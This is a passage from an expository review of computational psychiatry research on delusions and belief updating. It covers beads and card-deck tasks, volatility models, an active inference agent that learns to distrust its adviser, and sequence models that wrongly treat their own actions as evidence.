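Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so they are zero when both jars are equally likely. The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly the new bead favours one jar, and is negative if the bead favours the other. For a correct Bayesian, both weights are 1 and the equation is Bayes' rule written as a sum.

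Suppose three blue beads in a row come from a jar that is either 60% blue or 60% green. Each blue bead has a log-likelihood ratio of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Starting from even odds with both weights at 1, the log-odds rise to 0.405, 0.811 and 1.216, and belief in the blue jar rises to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77. If w1, the weight on the previous log-odds, is 1.2, the log-odds are 1.2 × 0.405 + 0.405, or 0.892, after the second bead and 1.476 after the third. Belief in the blue jar is then 0.81 instead of 0.77.

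Setting w2 to 1.2 and leaving w1 at 1 would also bring belief to 0.81 after three blue beads, but a green bead drawn next would distinguish the two errors. Belief would fall from 0.77 to 0.69 for the correct reasoner and from 0.81 to 0.73 for one who overweights new beads. For one who overweights the old belief, it would fall only from 0.81 to 0.80.

After a fourth blue bead, the person with w1 at 1.2 would be at 0.898, and a green bead would then move them up to 0.901. Contrary evidence would strengthen the belief, as with the frightened person and the calm dog. The 1.2 is only an illustration, but a small, steady error in one weight could make a belief immovable in this way.

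In Baker and colleagues' patients, w1 was the weight that correlated with the severity of delusions. Patients with more severe delusions relied more on what they had concluded early in a round. Baker and colleagues argue that this would naturally make delusional beliefs rigid. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the standard account, in which new evidence gets too much weight.

*Transdiagnostic Anxiety-Related Increases in Information Sampling are Associated With Altered Valuation* (Rapp, Ashinoff and colleagues, 2024) adds that in Baker's study this reliance on earlier information explained why some people with schizophrenia drew more beads, the opposite of jumping to conclusions. The game's incentives may be part of the reason. Rapp and colleagues used Baker's version of the task, in which players began each round with $30, paid 30 cents per bead for up to eight beads, and lost $15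 for naming the wrong jar. Players also had to stay for at least half an hour, so guessing quickly did not let them leave early.

Rapp and colleagues themselves tested 35 people with anxiety or compulsive disorders and 23 healthy controls. More anxious participants drew more beads, but neither weight in the equation explained this. A second model, which compared the benefits and drawbacks of drawing, suggested that they minded a wrong guess more relative to having to draw another bead. People can draw extra beads because they update their beliefs unusually or because they dislike being wrong, and only their probability estimates can show which.

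Jardri and colleagues tested circular inference with a task related to the beads task. Participants saw two baskets whose sizes showed how much a fisherman preferred each of two lakes. They then saw the mix of fish in each lake and judged where he had caught a red one. The baskets supplied the prior and the fish supplied the evidence, so the experimenters could vary each separately. In the ordinary beads task, the prior comes mostly from earlier beads, so a high w1 could mean that a person trusts their conclusions too much or counts the same beads again.

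### Decks that change without warning

The jar stays the same throughout a round of the beads task, so old evidence never goes out of date. *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) studied what people believe about change by having participants choose between three decks of cards 160 times. A winning card earned 100 points and a losing card took away 50. At first the decks won 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Players knew that the best deck might change, but not when. Whenever a player had picked the best deck in nine out of ten consecutive turns, the decks swapped odds. Halfway through, the odds also moved closer together, to 80%, 40% and 20%, again without warning.

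The player therefore has to work out whether a loss is bad luck or a sign of a swap. Wins are easier to interpret. In the first half, the best deck earns an average of 85 points a turn, the middle one earns 25 and the worst loses 35, so a player who has just won on the best deck should nearly always stay with it. Leaving a deck straight after a win is called win-switching.

Reed and colleagues analysed the choices with the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, Mathys and colleagues' model of learning in changing surroundings. The lowest of its three levels registers wins and losses, the middle level estimates how good each deck is, and the top level estimates volatility, or how quickly the decks are changing. Fitting the model to a person's choices gives estimates of how much volatility they expected at the start, how readily they revised that expectation, how fast they learned about the decks at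 baseline, and how strongly any apparent change sped up that learning.

Expecting too much volatility can make a player doubt a good deck even after a win. Suppose a deck wins 90% of the time while it is the best and 30% of the time on average once it is not. A player who expects a 5% chance of a swap before each turn, and who has just won on the best deck, should estimate about a 7% chance that it will no longer be the best next turn. For a player who expects a 30% chance of a swap, that estimate should be about 39% (ignoring swaps back). Staying is still the better bet, but in the model higher expected volatility also makes choices more random, so this player will often switch decks.

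The first experiment tested 32 people in a laboratory, half of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis. The 11 who scored high on a paranoia questionnaire triggered 2.5 swaps on average, compared with 4.8 for the others, although the two groups' points did not differ reliably. In the first half, the more paranoid players switched after 24% of their wins and the others after 8%, but with so few people this difference could have been chance. According to the model, the more paranoid players expected more volatility than the others at the start of the game. After the odds changed, only the less paranoid players significantly revised their expectation.

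Reed and colleagues then tested 307 people online with four versions of the game. The 73 with high paranoia switched more after wins but were no more likely to stay with a deck after a loss. The differences in the model's estimates were largely limited to the version in which the odds went from easy to hard, as in the laboratory, so they may appear only after a person learns a clear pattern and it then becomes less clear. But only 16 of the 72 people who played that version had high paranoia, which is a small group to base an account of paranoia on.

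A drug experiment on rats provides the most direct evidence about cause. Methamphetamine can make people paranoid, and Reed and colleagues reanalysed earlier data on rats that had received either the drug, in rising doses over 23 days, or salt water. The rats poked their noses into one of three ports, which gave sugar pellets with probabilities of 70%, 30% and 10%, and the best and worst ports sometimes swapped. After the drug, the seven drugged rats left ports that had just given a pellet more often than the ten controls did, and the model's estimate of the volatility they expected had risen. Unlike the paranoid people, they also kept returning to ports that had just given no pellet. The drug altered how the rats learned, but the experiment could not test whether they believed others meant them harm.

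Reed and colleagues suggest that someone who keeps detecting change may be quick to reclassify a friend as an enemy. They also address the objection that a delusion is a fixed belief, while these players seem unable to settle on one. On their account, the fixed belief is at the top level. A player who is certain that everything keeps changing will hold every other belief loosely and be slow to learn that things have stopped changing.

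### How well the card-deck results replicate

Suthaharan, Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis*, replaced the decks with three possible collaborators who might raise or lower the player's score. More paranoid people again switched more after wins, and the effect was no larger than with cards. Paranoia accounted for about 13% of the variation in this switching (effect size 0.134). The paper reports an effect size of 0.154 for the card version, but that figure comes from the 72 people in Reed's online study, so only the collaborator version is a new test.

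They kept testing people online as the COVID-19 pandemic began, reaching a total of 1,010 participants. The difference in win-switching between more and less paranoid people disappeared during lockdown and returned when the country reopened. It appeared again in another 405 people tested that autumn. If win-switching reflects a fault in how a person learns, the fault must depend heavily on circumstances. In the social version, people who switched more after wins were more likely to think that the collaborators had sabotaged them, but the correlation was only 0.26.

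Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024), in *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, tested 452 people, including 181 at high clinical risk of psychosis. The 65 with high paranoia again switched decks more often after wins, but the effect size was only 0.03. Being at high clinical risk made no difference to switching. Research assistants guided these participants over video, whereas the earlier online players worked alone. A careless player who clicks at random will leave winning decks and may also agree with strange items on a questionnaire, which would inflate the link between switching and paranoia. Supervision may therefore partly explain the smaller effect, though the samples also differed in other ways.

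The most recent comparison, *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating* (Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues, 2026), addresses a new question by reanalysing data from 403 of the 1,010 pandemic participants.

| Study | People | Extra win-switching with high paranoia | Volatility expected at the start | Revising that expectation | Reaction to apparent change |
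|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues, laboratory | 32 | 24% against 8% in the first half, not significant | higher | no overall difference | stronger |
| Reed and colleagues, online, easy to hard | 72 | effect size 0.154 | higher | no difference | stronger |
| Suthaharan and colleagues, social version | 130 | effect size 0.134 | higher, when pooled with the 72 | slower, when pooled with the 72 | stronger |
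| Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues | 452 | effect size 0.03 | no difference | slower | no difference |
| Freeland and colleagues | 403 | present (p = 0.015) | higher | slower | no difference |

Win-switching has held up better than the explanation for it. Reed and colleagues' most robust finding was that paranoid people react more strongly to apparent change, but the two largest samples in the table did not show this effect. Those samples instead suggest that paranoid people are slow to revise how much volatility they expect, an effect that Reed's online study did not find.

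Part of the problem may be that we can learn too little about what a person believes from their choices between three decks. Freeland and colleagues simulated players with known settings, fitted the model to the simulated choices and checked whether it recovered those settings. The true and estimated values correlated at only 0.45 for the setting that controls how fast a player revises expected volatility, compared with at least 0.74 for the other settings. They concede that a better model of the task probably exists. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues got better results at the top level of the model, but had difficulty recovering two settings that affect it.

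Freeland and colleagues tested whether win-switching is specific to paranoia. They grouped the 403 people, all from the general population, by symptoms of both paranoia and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and often feel driven to repeat actions such as checking a lock. The two sets of symptoms had a correlation of 0.63, and people high in both switched most after wins. Once the analysis adjusted for this overlap, paranoia was associated with slow revision of expected volatility, and OCD symptoms were associated with slow learning about the decks themselves. Win-switching alone therefore does not identify paranoia. Fitting the model to people's choices might distinguish paranoia from OCD symptoms, but the distinction depends partly on the setting that the model recovers least accurately.

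Win-switching may also provide little evidence about delusions that are not paranoid. Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues gave the same people a second task, in which they played a doctor looking for the cause of a patient's allergy. Participants first learned that bananas caused a reaction and then that bananas and mushrooms together did. Bananas already explained the second reaction, so it gave no reason to blame mushrooms. People with strong conviction in other delusion-like beliefs, such as that events carry special messages for them, tended to blame the mushrooms anyway but otherwise learned normally. Paranoid people blamed them too, but also learned less about a food that was informative. The two groups may have different faults, and a single theory of how the brain weighs evidence would have to explain both.

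### Missing the changes that do happen

In *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder*, Fromm, Wieland and colleagues (2025) found that 19 patients were slower than 40 healthy people to abandon an old belief when the world really did change. If patients expected too much change, they should have been quicker. Participants predicted where a hidden helicopter would drop its next bag. Wind scattered the bags a little, and the helicopter usually stayed in one place but occasionally moved. A small miss was therefore probably due to wind, while a large one meant that the helicopter had moved.

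After a move, the best response is to shift the prediction almost all the way to the new bag. Healthy participants shifted it 84% of the way on average and patients 75%. If the prediction was 30 and the bag landed at 70, the average healthy participant would move to about 64 and the average patient to 60. Patients therefore responded too little to the errors that mattered most, but over the whole task the two groups learned at similar speeds, and Fromm and colleagues found no direct evidence that patients overestimated volatility in general.

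It is uncertain how much this has to do with delusions. The patients also had poorer verbal memory and processed information more slowly, and when Fromm and colleagues adjusted for both, the groups no longer differed significantly in how they used signs of change. However, people whose predictions were less accurate overall still reported more delusion-like ideas after the same adjustment.

Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal are related to psychosis proneness*, found similar inflexibility in people from the general population. Their 90 participants watched a series of spots on a screen, each representing a football kicked by one of two players with poor aim. The players could swap between kicks, and participants had to say who had taken the last one. The chance of a swap was 10% each time, so someone who was 95% sure who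 had just kicked should have been only 86% sure who would kick next. Earlier kicks therefore quickly lost value as evidence. Yet late kicks influenced answers less in the fifth of participants most prone to psychosis than in the least prone fifth. The most prone group's pupils also widened less as they watched, which suggests a weaker response in the arousal systems that help the brain give more weight to surprising evidence.

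These results are compatible with the card-deck findings. A person who is bad at telling noise from change will sometimes abandon a good option for no reason and sometimes miss a real change, and the rats on methamphetamine made both kinds of error. The participants also differed. Most of the card players were members of the public, and only a minority of them had high paranoia, whereas Fromm's patients had been ill for almost ten years on average. This would fit the two-phase theory, in which beliefs are unstable early on and rigid later, but none of these studies followed the same people from one phase to the other.

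### Seeing the evidence and failing to use it

A person can keep a false belief by never meeting evidence against it, or by meeting the evidence and failing to use it. Either failure could also occur in a language model that searches for information. The card task allows the first kind, because players see only the result of the deck they choose. Someone who wrongly wrote off a good deck and never tried it again would not discover the mistake. But paranoid players switched decks more than others did, so their problem is unlikely to be a lack of varied evidence.

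Psychologists study the second kind of failure with tests of the "bias against disconfirmatory evidence". Participants receive a series of clues about a situation and rate several explanations after each clue. Some are lures, which seem likely at first but less likely as the clues accumulate. One explanation is true but may look doubtful at the start, and one is absurd throughout. A person with the bias keeps rating the lures highly after the clues have ruled them out.

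In the usual test, everybody sees every clue, so a participant who keeps believing a lure may have stopped paying attention. Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024), in *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy*, dealt with this by letting people refuse clues. They recruited 196 people online, analysed 175 of them, and measured their positive schizotypy, a tendency towards unusual beliefs and perceptions that resemble mild psychotic symptoms. Each participant went through 24 social scenes, each shown first as a heavily blurred picture, then a slightly blurred one and finally a clear one. In one scene, other footballers crowd around you. They might be making fun of you or stopping you from starting a fight, but the clear picture shows that they are celebrating how well you played. After each picture, participants could skip the next one in exchange for a filler task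 and a short wait.

People high in positive schizotypy skipped no more pictures than others (p = 0.65). Skipping was common enough for a difference to show, since only 92 of the 175 participants viewed even one scene in full. But people with high scores revised their beliefs much less. Most people came to prefer the true explanation as the picture cleared, whereas those with high scores still rated it about the same as the lures at the end. This difference remained when Zhao and colleagues looked only at scenes that people had chosen to view in full.

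As the picture cleared, people with high scores raised their rating of the true explanation but did not lower their ratings of the lures. They also gave higher ratings to the absurd explanations. They seem to have accepted nearly everything rather than clung to a first guess, so new evidence added possibilities without removing old ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this liberal acceptance may be part of how unusual beliefs take hold.

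The study counts against the idea that people prone to psychosis are generally uninterested in further evidence, but they may still avoid it in daily life. Looking at a photograph of strangers involves no risk or fear, whereas the man who stays indoors would have to risk, as he sees it, an attack by his neighbours to learn that he is wrong. Zhao and colleagues also recruited people who had shown good attention in earlier online studies, which may have excluded the least motivated, and did not require participants to have a diagnosis.

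Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026), in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, tested whether these measures are related to how firmly patients hold their delusions. The tests they gave to 75 patients recently hospitalized with acute psychosis included one for the bias against disconfirmatory evidence and a version of the beads task that used fish from two lakes. They then looked for measures that rose and fell together across patients. The number of fish a patient needed before deciding grouped with memory and verbal fluency, so jumping to conclusions in these patients seems to have reflected general ability more than a distinctive way of reasoning. How often patients changed their minds about the lake grouped mainly with failure to use contrary clues, and Halverson and colleagues called this group of measures "belief updating".

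Only the belief-updating measures predicted how convinced patients were of their main delusion. Anxiety, low mood and repetitive negative thinking predicted how much the delusion distressed them and how much they thought about it. General ability predicted none of the three. The belief-updating result comes closer than any other from these tasks to linking a fault in weighing evidence to how firmly patients hold an actual delusion.

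This link is weak, however. Belief updating accounted for about 6% of the variation in conviction, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.060) after Halverson and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Belief updating also did not predict how convinced the same patients were of their other unusual ideas. Because Halverson and colleagues analysed a single assessment of each patient, they could not tell whether poor updating had made the delusions firmer or patients with firmer delusions had become worse at using evidence.

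## A simulated agent that stops trusting its adviser

Researchers can build a fault in weighing evidence into a simulated agent and see whether a delusion follows. Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022) did this in *Everything is connected*, using an active inference agent that plays a card game with help from an adviser. They wanted to explain why delusions in schizophrenia are held with great certainty when the evidence suggests that the brain's model of the world is unusually uncertain. They propose that a delusion may be a mental habit, and that someone who is habitually suspicious may, for that reason alone, come to believe that other people are untrustworthy.

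### The card game

The agent plays 250 rounds. In each round an adviser recommends a blue or a green card, the agent picks one, and feedback shows whether the pick was correct. The correct colour is random. A trustworthy adviser is right 90% of the time and an untrustworthy one 10% of the time. In some runs the adviser is trustworthy throughout, and in others it is untrustworthy for the first 125 rounds and then trustworthy.

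Since there are only two cards, the agent can learn about the adviser from the feedback whichever card it picks. For example, if the adviser recommends blue, and the agent picks green and gets the feedback "incorrect", the advice was probably good. So the agent cannot protect a false belief by choosing what to observe, unlike the diner who never tries the new restaurant. If it misjudges the adviser, the cause must be how it uses the evidence.

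The feedback is 90% reliable by design, but Adams and colleagues vary the agent's own estimate of that reliability, called its feedback precision, from 0.6 to 0.99. As a simplification, the agent treats each round as if it had a new adviser, so it carries over only its habits and no beliefs about the previous adviser.

Besides picking a card, the agent takes the mental action of trusting or distrusting the adviser. Adams and colleagues compare distrust to thinking "I am not going to believe anything you say". A policy combines the two choices, for example "trust the adviser and pick blue".

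### How an attitude becomes a belief

The agent does not simply know which policy it is following. In the version of active inference that Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, set out, an agent has to infer its policy along with everything else, and it learns habits by observing its own behaviour. It then forms its beliefs about the world by averaging over the policies it might be following:

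Q(s) = sum over policies of Q(s | policy) × Q(policy)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "the adviser is trustworthy". Q(s | policy) is the probability of that state if the agent is following a particular policy, and Q(policy) is the probability that the agent is following it.

This is sensible when actions change the world. If you are 80% sure that you will open a window, and it will stay shut otherwise, you should be 80% sure that it will be open. Adams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trust. In the agent's model, trusting the adviser makes the adviser trustworthy, and distrusting the adviser makes the adviser untrustworthy. Q(s | policy) is then 1 for every policy that includes trust and 0 for every policy that includes distrust, so the sum reduces to

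Q(adviser is trustworthy) = Q(agent is trusting)

The agent therefore treats any evidence of its own distrust as evidence that the adviser is untrustworthy. The actual game has no such link, because the agent's attitude does not affect the adviser.

A habit provides such a reason. The agent keeps a count for each policy and adds to it whenever it follows that policy, whether or not the result was good. If it is unsure which policy it followed, it divides the count among them in proportion to their probabilities. The counts determine which policy it expects to follow next. Suppose an agent starts with two counts for trust and two for distrust, and then distrusts the adviser ten times. Distrust now has 12 of the 14 counts, so the agent starts the next round 86% sure that the adviser is untrustworthy. If it had started with 600 counts for each, the same ten rounds would have brought it only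 to 50.4%. Adams and colleagues call this starting number habit resistance.

Habits are useful to the agent because they are its only memory from one round to the next. When the adviser was trustworthy throughout, an agent that could not form habits picked the correct card 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. An otherwise identical agent that learned a habit of trust was correct 72% of the time.

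### Changing the agent one step at a time

Adams and colleagues say that an agent has made a false inference if, after seeing the feedback, it still favours the wrong conclusion about the adviser. To count as deluded, it has to meet three criteria:

- **Falsity:** more than 66% of its inferences are false. If the adviser changes halfway, the threshold is 33%, because a fixed belief can be wrong only about half the time.
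- **Certainty:** it makes more than 66% of its false inferences with over 80% confidence. The scale runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for certainty, so this means a probability above 90%.
- **Incorrigibility:** more than 66% of its false inferences are followed by another in the next round.

The table compares five agents in the version of the game where the adviser becomes trustworthy halfway through.

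| Feedback precision | Learns habits | Mood | Rounds with a false inference | Deluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | none | 0% | no |
| 0.75 | yes | none | 41.2% | no |
| 0.6 | no | none | 0% | no |
| 0.9 | yes | negative | 0% | no |
| 0.75 | yes | negative | 45.2% | yes |

The first agent learns to distrust the adviser during the bad half of the game. By round 125, it starts each round giving the adviser only about a 20% chance of being trustworthy. After the adviser improves, feedback corrects this expectation each round, and the agent's habit of distrust slowly fades.

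The second agent differs only in its feedback precision. A rough calculation shows the effect when an agent gives the true answer a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Feedback that the agent considers 90% reliable multiplies those odds by 9, raising them to 9 to 4, or 69%. Feedback that it considers 75% reliable multiplies them by only 3, raising them to 3 to 4, or 43%, so the agent still favours the wrong answer. By the same calculation, feedback of this precision cannot overturn an expectation below 25%. In the simulation, the second agent's false inferences began when its expectation fell below that level, at around round 40.

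This agent often makes false inferences but is seldom certain of them, and it recovers. In the example, its final belief of 43% adds 0.43 of a count to trust and 0.57 to distrust. Because 43% is higher than the 20% it started with, the habit of distrust weakens a little even though the inference was false. In the simulation, the false inferences had stopped by the last few rounds.

The third agent has the worst feedback precision but makes no false inferences. Since it learns no habits, it starts every round at 50%, and even weak evidence is enough to tip it the right way. Oddly, it becomes much surer of its conclusion when the feedback is "correct" than when it is "incorrect", even though it picked the card by guessing. The agent expects to be correct, by a factor of about 400, so it believes "correct" feedback more readily. Adams and colleagues suggest that this could explain why people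 come to like an option more after choosing it, even when they chose at random.

The last two agents have emotions. Distrusting the adviser makes them twice as likely to be angry as calm, and trusting the adviser does the reverse. A negative mood is a standing expectation of being highly aroused, so distrust, which tends to bring anger, fits it better than trust. With a feedback precision of 0.9, the mood strengthens the habit of distrust, but the feedback still corrects every inference. At 0.75, the agent nearly always distrusts the adviser and stays almost certain that the adviser is untrustworthy through 125 rounds of mostly good advice.

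The mood has this effect because it pushes in the same direction every round. Suppose, for illustration, that it cuts the odds of trust to a quarter. The odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 16, and after feedback in the adviser's favour they are 3 to 16, or 16%. This is less than the 20% the habit alone would give, so the habit of distrust grows even though the evidence was against it. With a feedback precision of 0.9, the result would have been 36% and the habit would have weakened. The agent is in effect counting its mood more than once, since the habit already includes the mood's influence on earlier rounds. Circular inference, the theory that the brain counts the same message repeatedly, describes a similar error within a single perception.

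### Nearly a thousand agents at a time

To check that these cases were not special, Adams and colleagues simulated five sets of 972 agents, with settings drawn from wide ranges. They gave each agent a delusion score from 0 to 3, the sum of the proportion of its inferences that were false, its average confidence in them, and the proportion followed by another. The table shows how many agents met the full criteria and how the score correlated with three of the settings.

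| Emotions | Adviser | Deluded | Feedback precision | Policy precision | Habit resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | always trustworthy | 0% | −0.54 | 0.32 | −0.40 |
| yes | always trustworthy | 1.3% | −0.63 | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| no | changes | 1.0% | −0.44 | 0.34 | −0.38 |
| yes | changes | 3.2% | −0.64 | 0.48 | −0.20 |
| yes, with simulated treatment | changes | 0.5% | −0.63 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

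Policy precision is how strongly the agent favours the policy that it expects to turn out best. If one of two policies looks better by one unit on the agent's scale, the agent gives that policy a probability of 56% at a policy precision of 0.25, 73% at 1, and 85% at 1.75. Because the agent's belief about the adviser is the same as its belief about its own attitude, a high policy precision also makes it surer about the adviser. Randomness in the agent's choice of actions, which a separate setting controls, had almost no correlation with the delusion score.

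The percentages depend on the ranges that Adams and colleagues chose, so they are not estimates of how common delusions should be. They think a feedback precision of 0.75 is plausible but that 0.6 is realistic only in dementia. The percentages also depend on the thresholds. In the set with the most delusions, changing all three thresholds from 66% to 60% raises the percentage from 3.2% to 4.6%, and changing them to 70% lowers it to 2.0%.

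Some agents made many false inferences even when the adviser had been trustworthy all along, as many as 82% in one run, so slowness to notice a change in the adviser does not explain all the errors. When the adviser did change, how long it was untrustworthy at the start made almost no difference to the score.

Emotions roughly tripled the number of delusions when the adviser changed. The strength of an agent's mood had little to do with how often it was wrong, but whether the mood was good or bad almost always determined whether the agent trusted the adviser too much or too little. Emotions also affected what the false beliefs were about. Agents without emotions were about as likely to develop a fixed habit about the colour of the card as about the adviser, while agents with emotions developed far more about the adviser. A general weakness in using feedback can therefore lead to a specifically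 social delusion if social attitudes are the ones tied to emotion.

The falsity criterion misses some agents that are just as rigid. An agent in a good mood may trust the adviser regardless of the feedback, but if the adviser is trustworthy, most of the agent's inferences are true and it does not count as deluded. Adams and colleagues concede this shortcoming. The same problem arises with the jealous wife whose husband really was unfaithful.

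### Basins of attraction

Adams and colleagues describe the deluded agents as caught in a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which a system ends up in the same state, as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs into the same lake. An agent inside the basin can receive a good deal of evidence against its belief and still return to it.

Several feedback loops create the basin. A habit of distrust makes the adviser seem untrustworthy, which gives the agent more reason for distrust. Distrust also brings anger, and the agent takes its anger as a sign that it has been distrustful. A third loop involves policy precision, which rises when events match the agent's expectations and then makes it choose the same policy more consistently. The agents with the most false inferences started with high policy precision, which rose further as they quickly formed strong habits. Their beliefs hardly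 changed from round to round. Other agents also formed substantial habits but could revise them, partly because their policy precision was lower.

No single setting is both necessary and sufficient for a delusion. Adams and colleagues found that low feedback precision was necessary, but the third agent had very low feedback precision and made no mistakes. Habits did not harm the first agent, and habits combined with a bad mood did not harm the fourth. Only a combination of settings made the belief both false and certain, and near the edge of a basin, a small change in one setting can determine whether an agent recovers. The deluded agents can therefore look like a separate group even though the settings vary smoothly across the population. If human delusions arise in this way, any single measure of how people update their beliefs should predict delusions only weakly, as tests on patients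 have found so far.

Adams and colleagues argue that their simulation can be reconciled with the standard account, in which the priors are too weak and the evidence is too strong, because the two models describe different levels. In a brain, the feedback their agent receives would be a conclusion that lower levels had already reached. Weak priors at those lower levels would therefore appear in the simulation as low feedback precision, which fits the proposal that priors are too weak at low levels and too strong at high ones.

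### Simulated treatment

Most antipsychotic drugs block D2 dopamine receptors. On one theory, dopamine in the brain's striatum signals policy precision. Adams and colleagues imitated a drug by lowering an agent's policy precision halfway towards the lowest value in the population once the agent had made ten false inferences. An agent at 1.75 therefore fell to 1.0, but one at 0.5 fell only to 0.375. The number of deluded agents dropped from 31 to 5 out of 972.

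The treatment made the agents' beliefs change more from round to round, so evidence could override their habits more often, but it did not weaken the habits themselves. That might help explain why patients who relapse tend to have their old delusion again instead of a new one, which Adams and colleagues attribute to the way habits return in familiar settings. But the treatment came early, after ten false inferences. The simulation shows that lower policy precision can stop a delusion from forming, which is easier than removing one that a person has held for years.

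An experiment on healthy men gives this some support. Mikus, Eisenegger and colleagues (2023), in *Blocking D2/D3 dopamine receptors in male participants increases volatility of beliefs*, gave participants either a placebo or a high dose of sulpiride, an antipsychotic, and analysed results from 76 of them. Each man played 25 rounds of an investment game with each of two partners, one who usually shared the proceeds and one who usually kept everything. Men on sulpiride changed their investments slightly more from one round to the next (effect size 0.24). On average, they invested and earned about as much as men on the placebo.

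A model fitted to their choices indicated that the drug made their beliefs about the partners less precise, mainly in men whose genes are associated with higher dopamine availability. The simulated treatment also had the most effect on agents with high policy precision. However, Mikus and colleagues attribute their result to uncertainty about the partner, not to lower confidence in one's own policies. Adams and colleagues propose a way to distinguish their theory from an older one, in which antipsychotics make irrelevant events seem less important. If their own theory is right, the drugs should mostly change how people use evidence about the policy they already favour.

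### Patients with real advisers

Hauke, Wobmann and colleagues, including Adams, tested people on a similar task in *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis* (2024). They compared 18 patients in a first episode of psychosis, 19 people at high risk and 19 healthy controls. Participants predicted the result of a lottery after seeing the true odds and a video of an adviser, whose intentions were stable at first and then changed more often.

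Patients and people at high risk adjusted less than controls when the adviser became changeable. A model in which perceived volatility drifts towards an equilibrium level fitted patients and high-risk people better than the usual model, which fitted controls better. People who saw the situation as increasingly volatile had paranoid delusions more often. These patients seemed to see the world as less stable, although Hauke and colleagues had suggested that people would see it as more and more stable as a delusion becomes fixed.

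The results fit one ingredient of the simulation, an uncertain model of the world. Adams and colleagues left volatility out to keep their agent simple, but they expected it to have much the same effect as low feedback precision. The results provide little evidence about the other ingredients. Hauke's and Mikus's models were both versions of the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter, in which beliefs about other people do not depend on the participant's own policy, so the results can't show whether a habit of distrust made an adviser seem untrustworthy.

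Loops are also hard to test in a short experiment. *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level* (2022) concerns another proposed cycle, in which people's explanations of events affect how they see themselves and vice versa. It examines each direction separately and leaves the full cycle to later research. Adams and colleagues recommend following the same people over time, because the idea of a basin of attraction concerns how beliefs develop, and a single session shows only the beliefs someone has reached.

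### How much of the result is built in

The most questionable part of the simulation is the assumption that distrusting the adviser makes the adviser untrustworthy. Averaging over policies is standard in active inference, but Adams and colleagues added this link for the task. Without it, a habit of distrust could still affect which card the agent picked, but it would no longer give the agent a reason to think badly of the adviser. The simulation therefore cannot be evidence that attitudes turn into beliefs, because it assumes that they do.

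All the simulated agents are assumed to have the link, and even in the worst set about 97% of them do not become deluded. With precise feedback the link is harmless and even useful, since it lets the agent learn from experience what advisers are usually like. An ordinary Bayesian that kept a running estimate of how many advisers are honest would learn much the same thing, and if it underrated its feedback, it could make mistakes like those of the second agent. The link has a stranger effect when something unrelated to the adviser, such as a bad mood, makes distrust more likely. The agent then wrongly treats the mood as evidence about whether the adviser is honest. Some sequence models make a related error when they treat their own actions as evidence about the world.

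An earlier model from the same group also depended heavily on what the researchers had built in. Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, simulated an agent in a conversation. Each of its policies was a sequence of speaking and listening. The agent used the same averaging, so inferring that it was its turn to listen gave it a reason to think it could hear a voice. It hallucinated voices only when its hearing was imprecise, and only with some sets of policies. In one test, an agent with six policies did not hallucinate even when its hearing was at its worst. It did hallucinate after the researchers deleted the policy it had been following, because none of the remaining five fitted the sounds as well. Raising policy precision caused hallucinations in only a few of the sets they tried.

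The deluded agent updates correctly under its own model, but the model is misspecified because it gives the feedback too little weight and includes a causal link that does not exist. Adams and colleagues call the agent Bayes-optimal, which makes its delusions sound more surprising than they are. They also cite a theorem that any pattern of decisions is optimal under some set of priors, so optimality in this sense rules out very little.

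The link is more plausible outside the game. People often become less friendly when they are treated with suspicion, so someone could learn from experience that distrust makes others hostile and then apply this where it doesn't hold. Adams and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out such effects on the other person. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* (2026) models a delusion shared by two people, using two agents that influence each other, so each agent's belief helps produce the evidence that the other sees. In a cusp catastrophe, a gradual change in conditions can cause a sudden jump from one stable state to another, and undoing the change may not bring the first state back.

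## Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

The simulated agent that stopped trusting its adviser treated its own attitude as evidence about the adviser because Adams and colleagues had built that link into it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed how sequence models, such as language models, can learn such a link from ordinary training data. These models learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Developers can turn one into an agent by having it predict what an expert would do next and then take the predicted action. But the model's own action, unlike an expert's, is not evidence of what the expert knows.

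Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion or an auto-suggestive delusion. They use "delusion" to mean a wrong inference and make no clinical claim. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the same error as a case of hidden confounding, in which an unobserved variable affects both the expert's action and the result.

### The prize and the frog

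Suppose one of two closed boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The model is trained on many of these games, but the data record only which box the expert opens and what is inside.

The model learns to predict these games as well as possible. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly raises the probability that the prize is there to 1.

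The model then plays alone. It predicts that the expert would open either box with probability 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | opens box 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 and if it were in box 2, respectively. The model is now certain of finding the prize, and it would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2.

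But the model chose at random, so it would have opened box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize was. The correct calculation is

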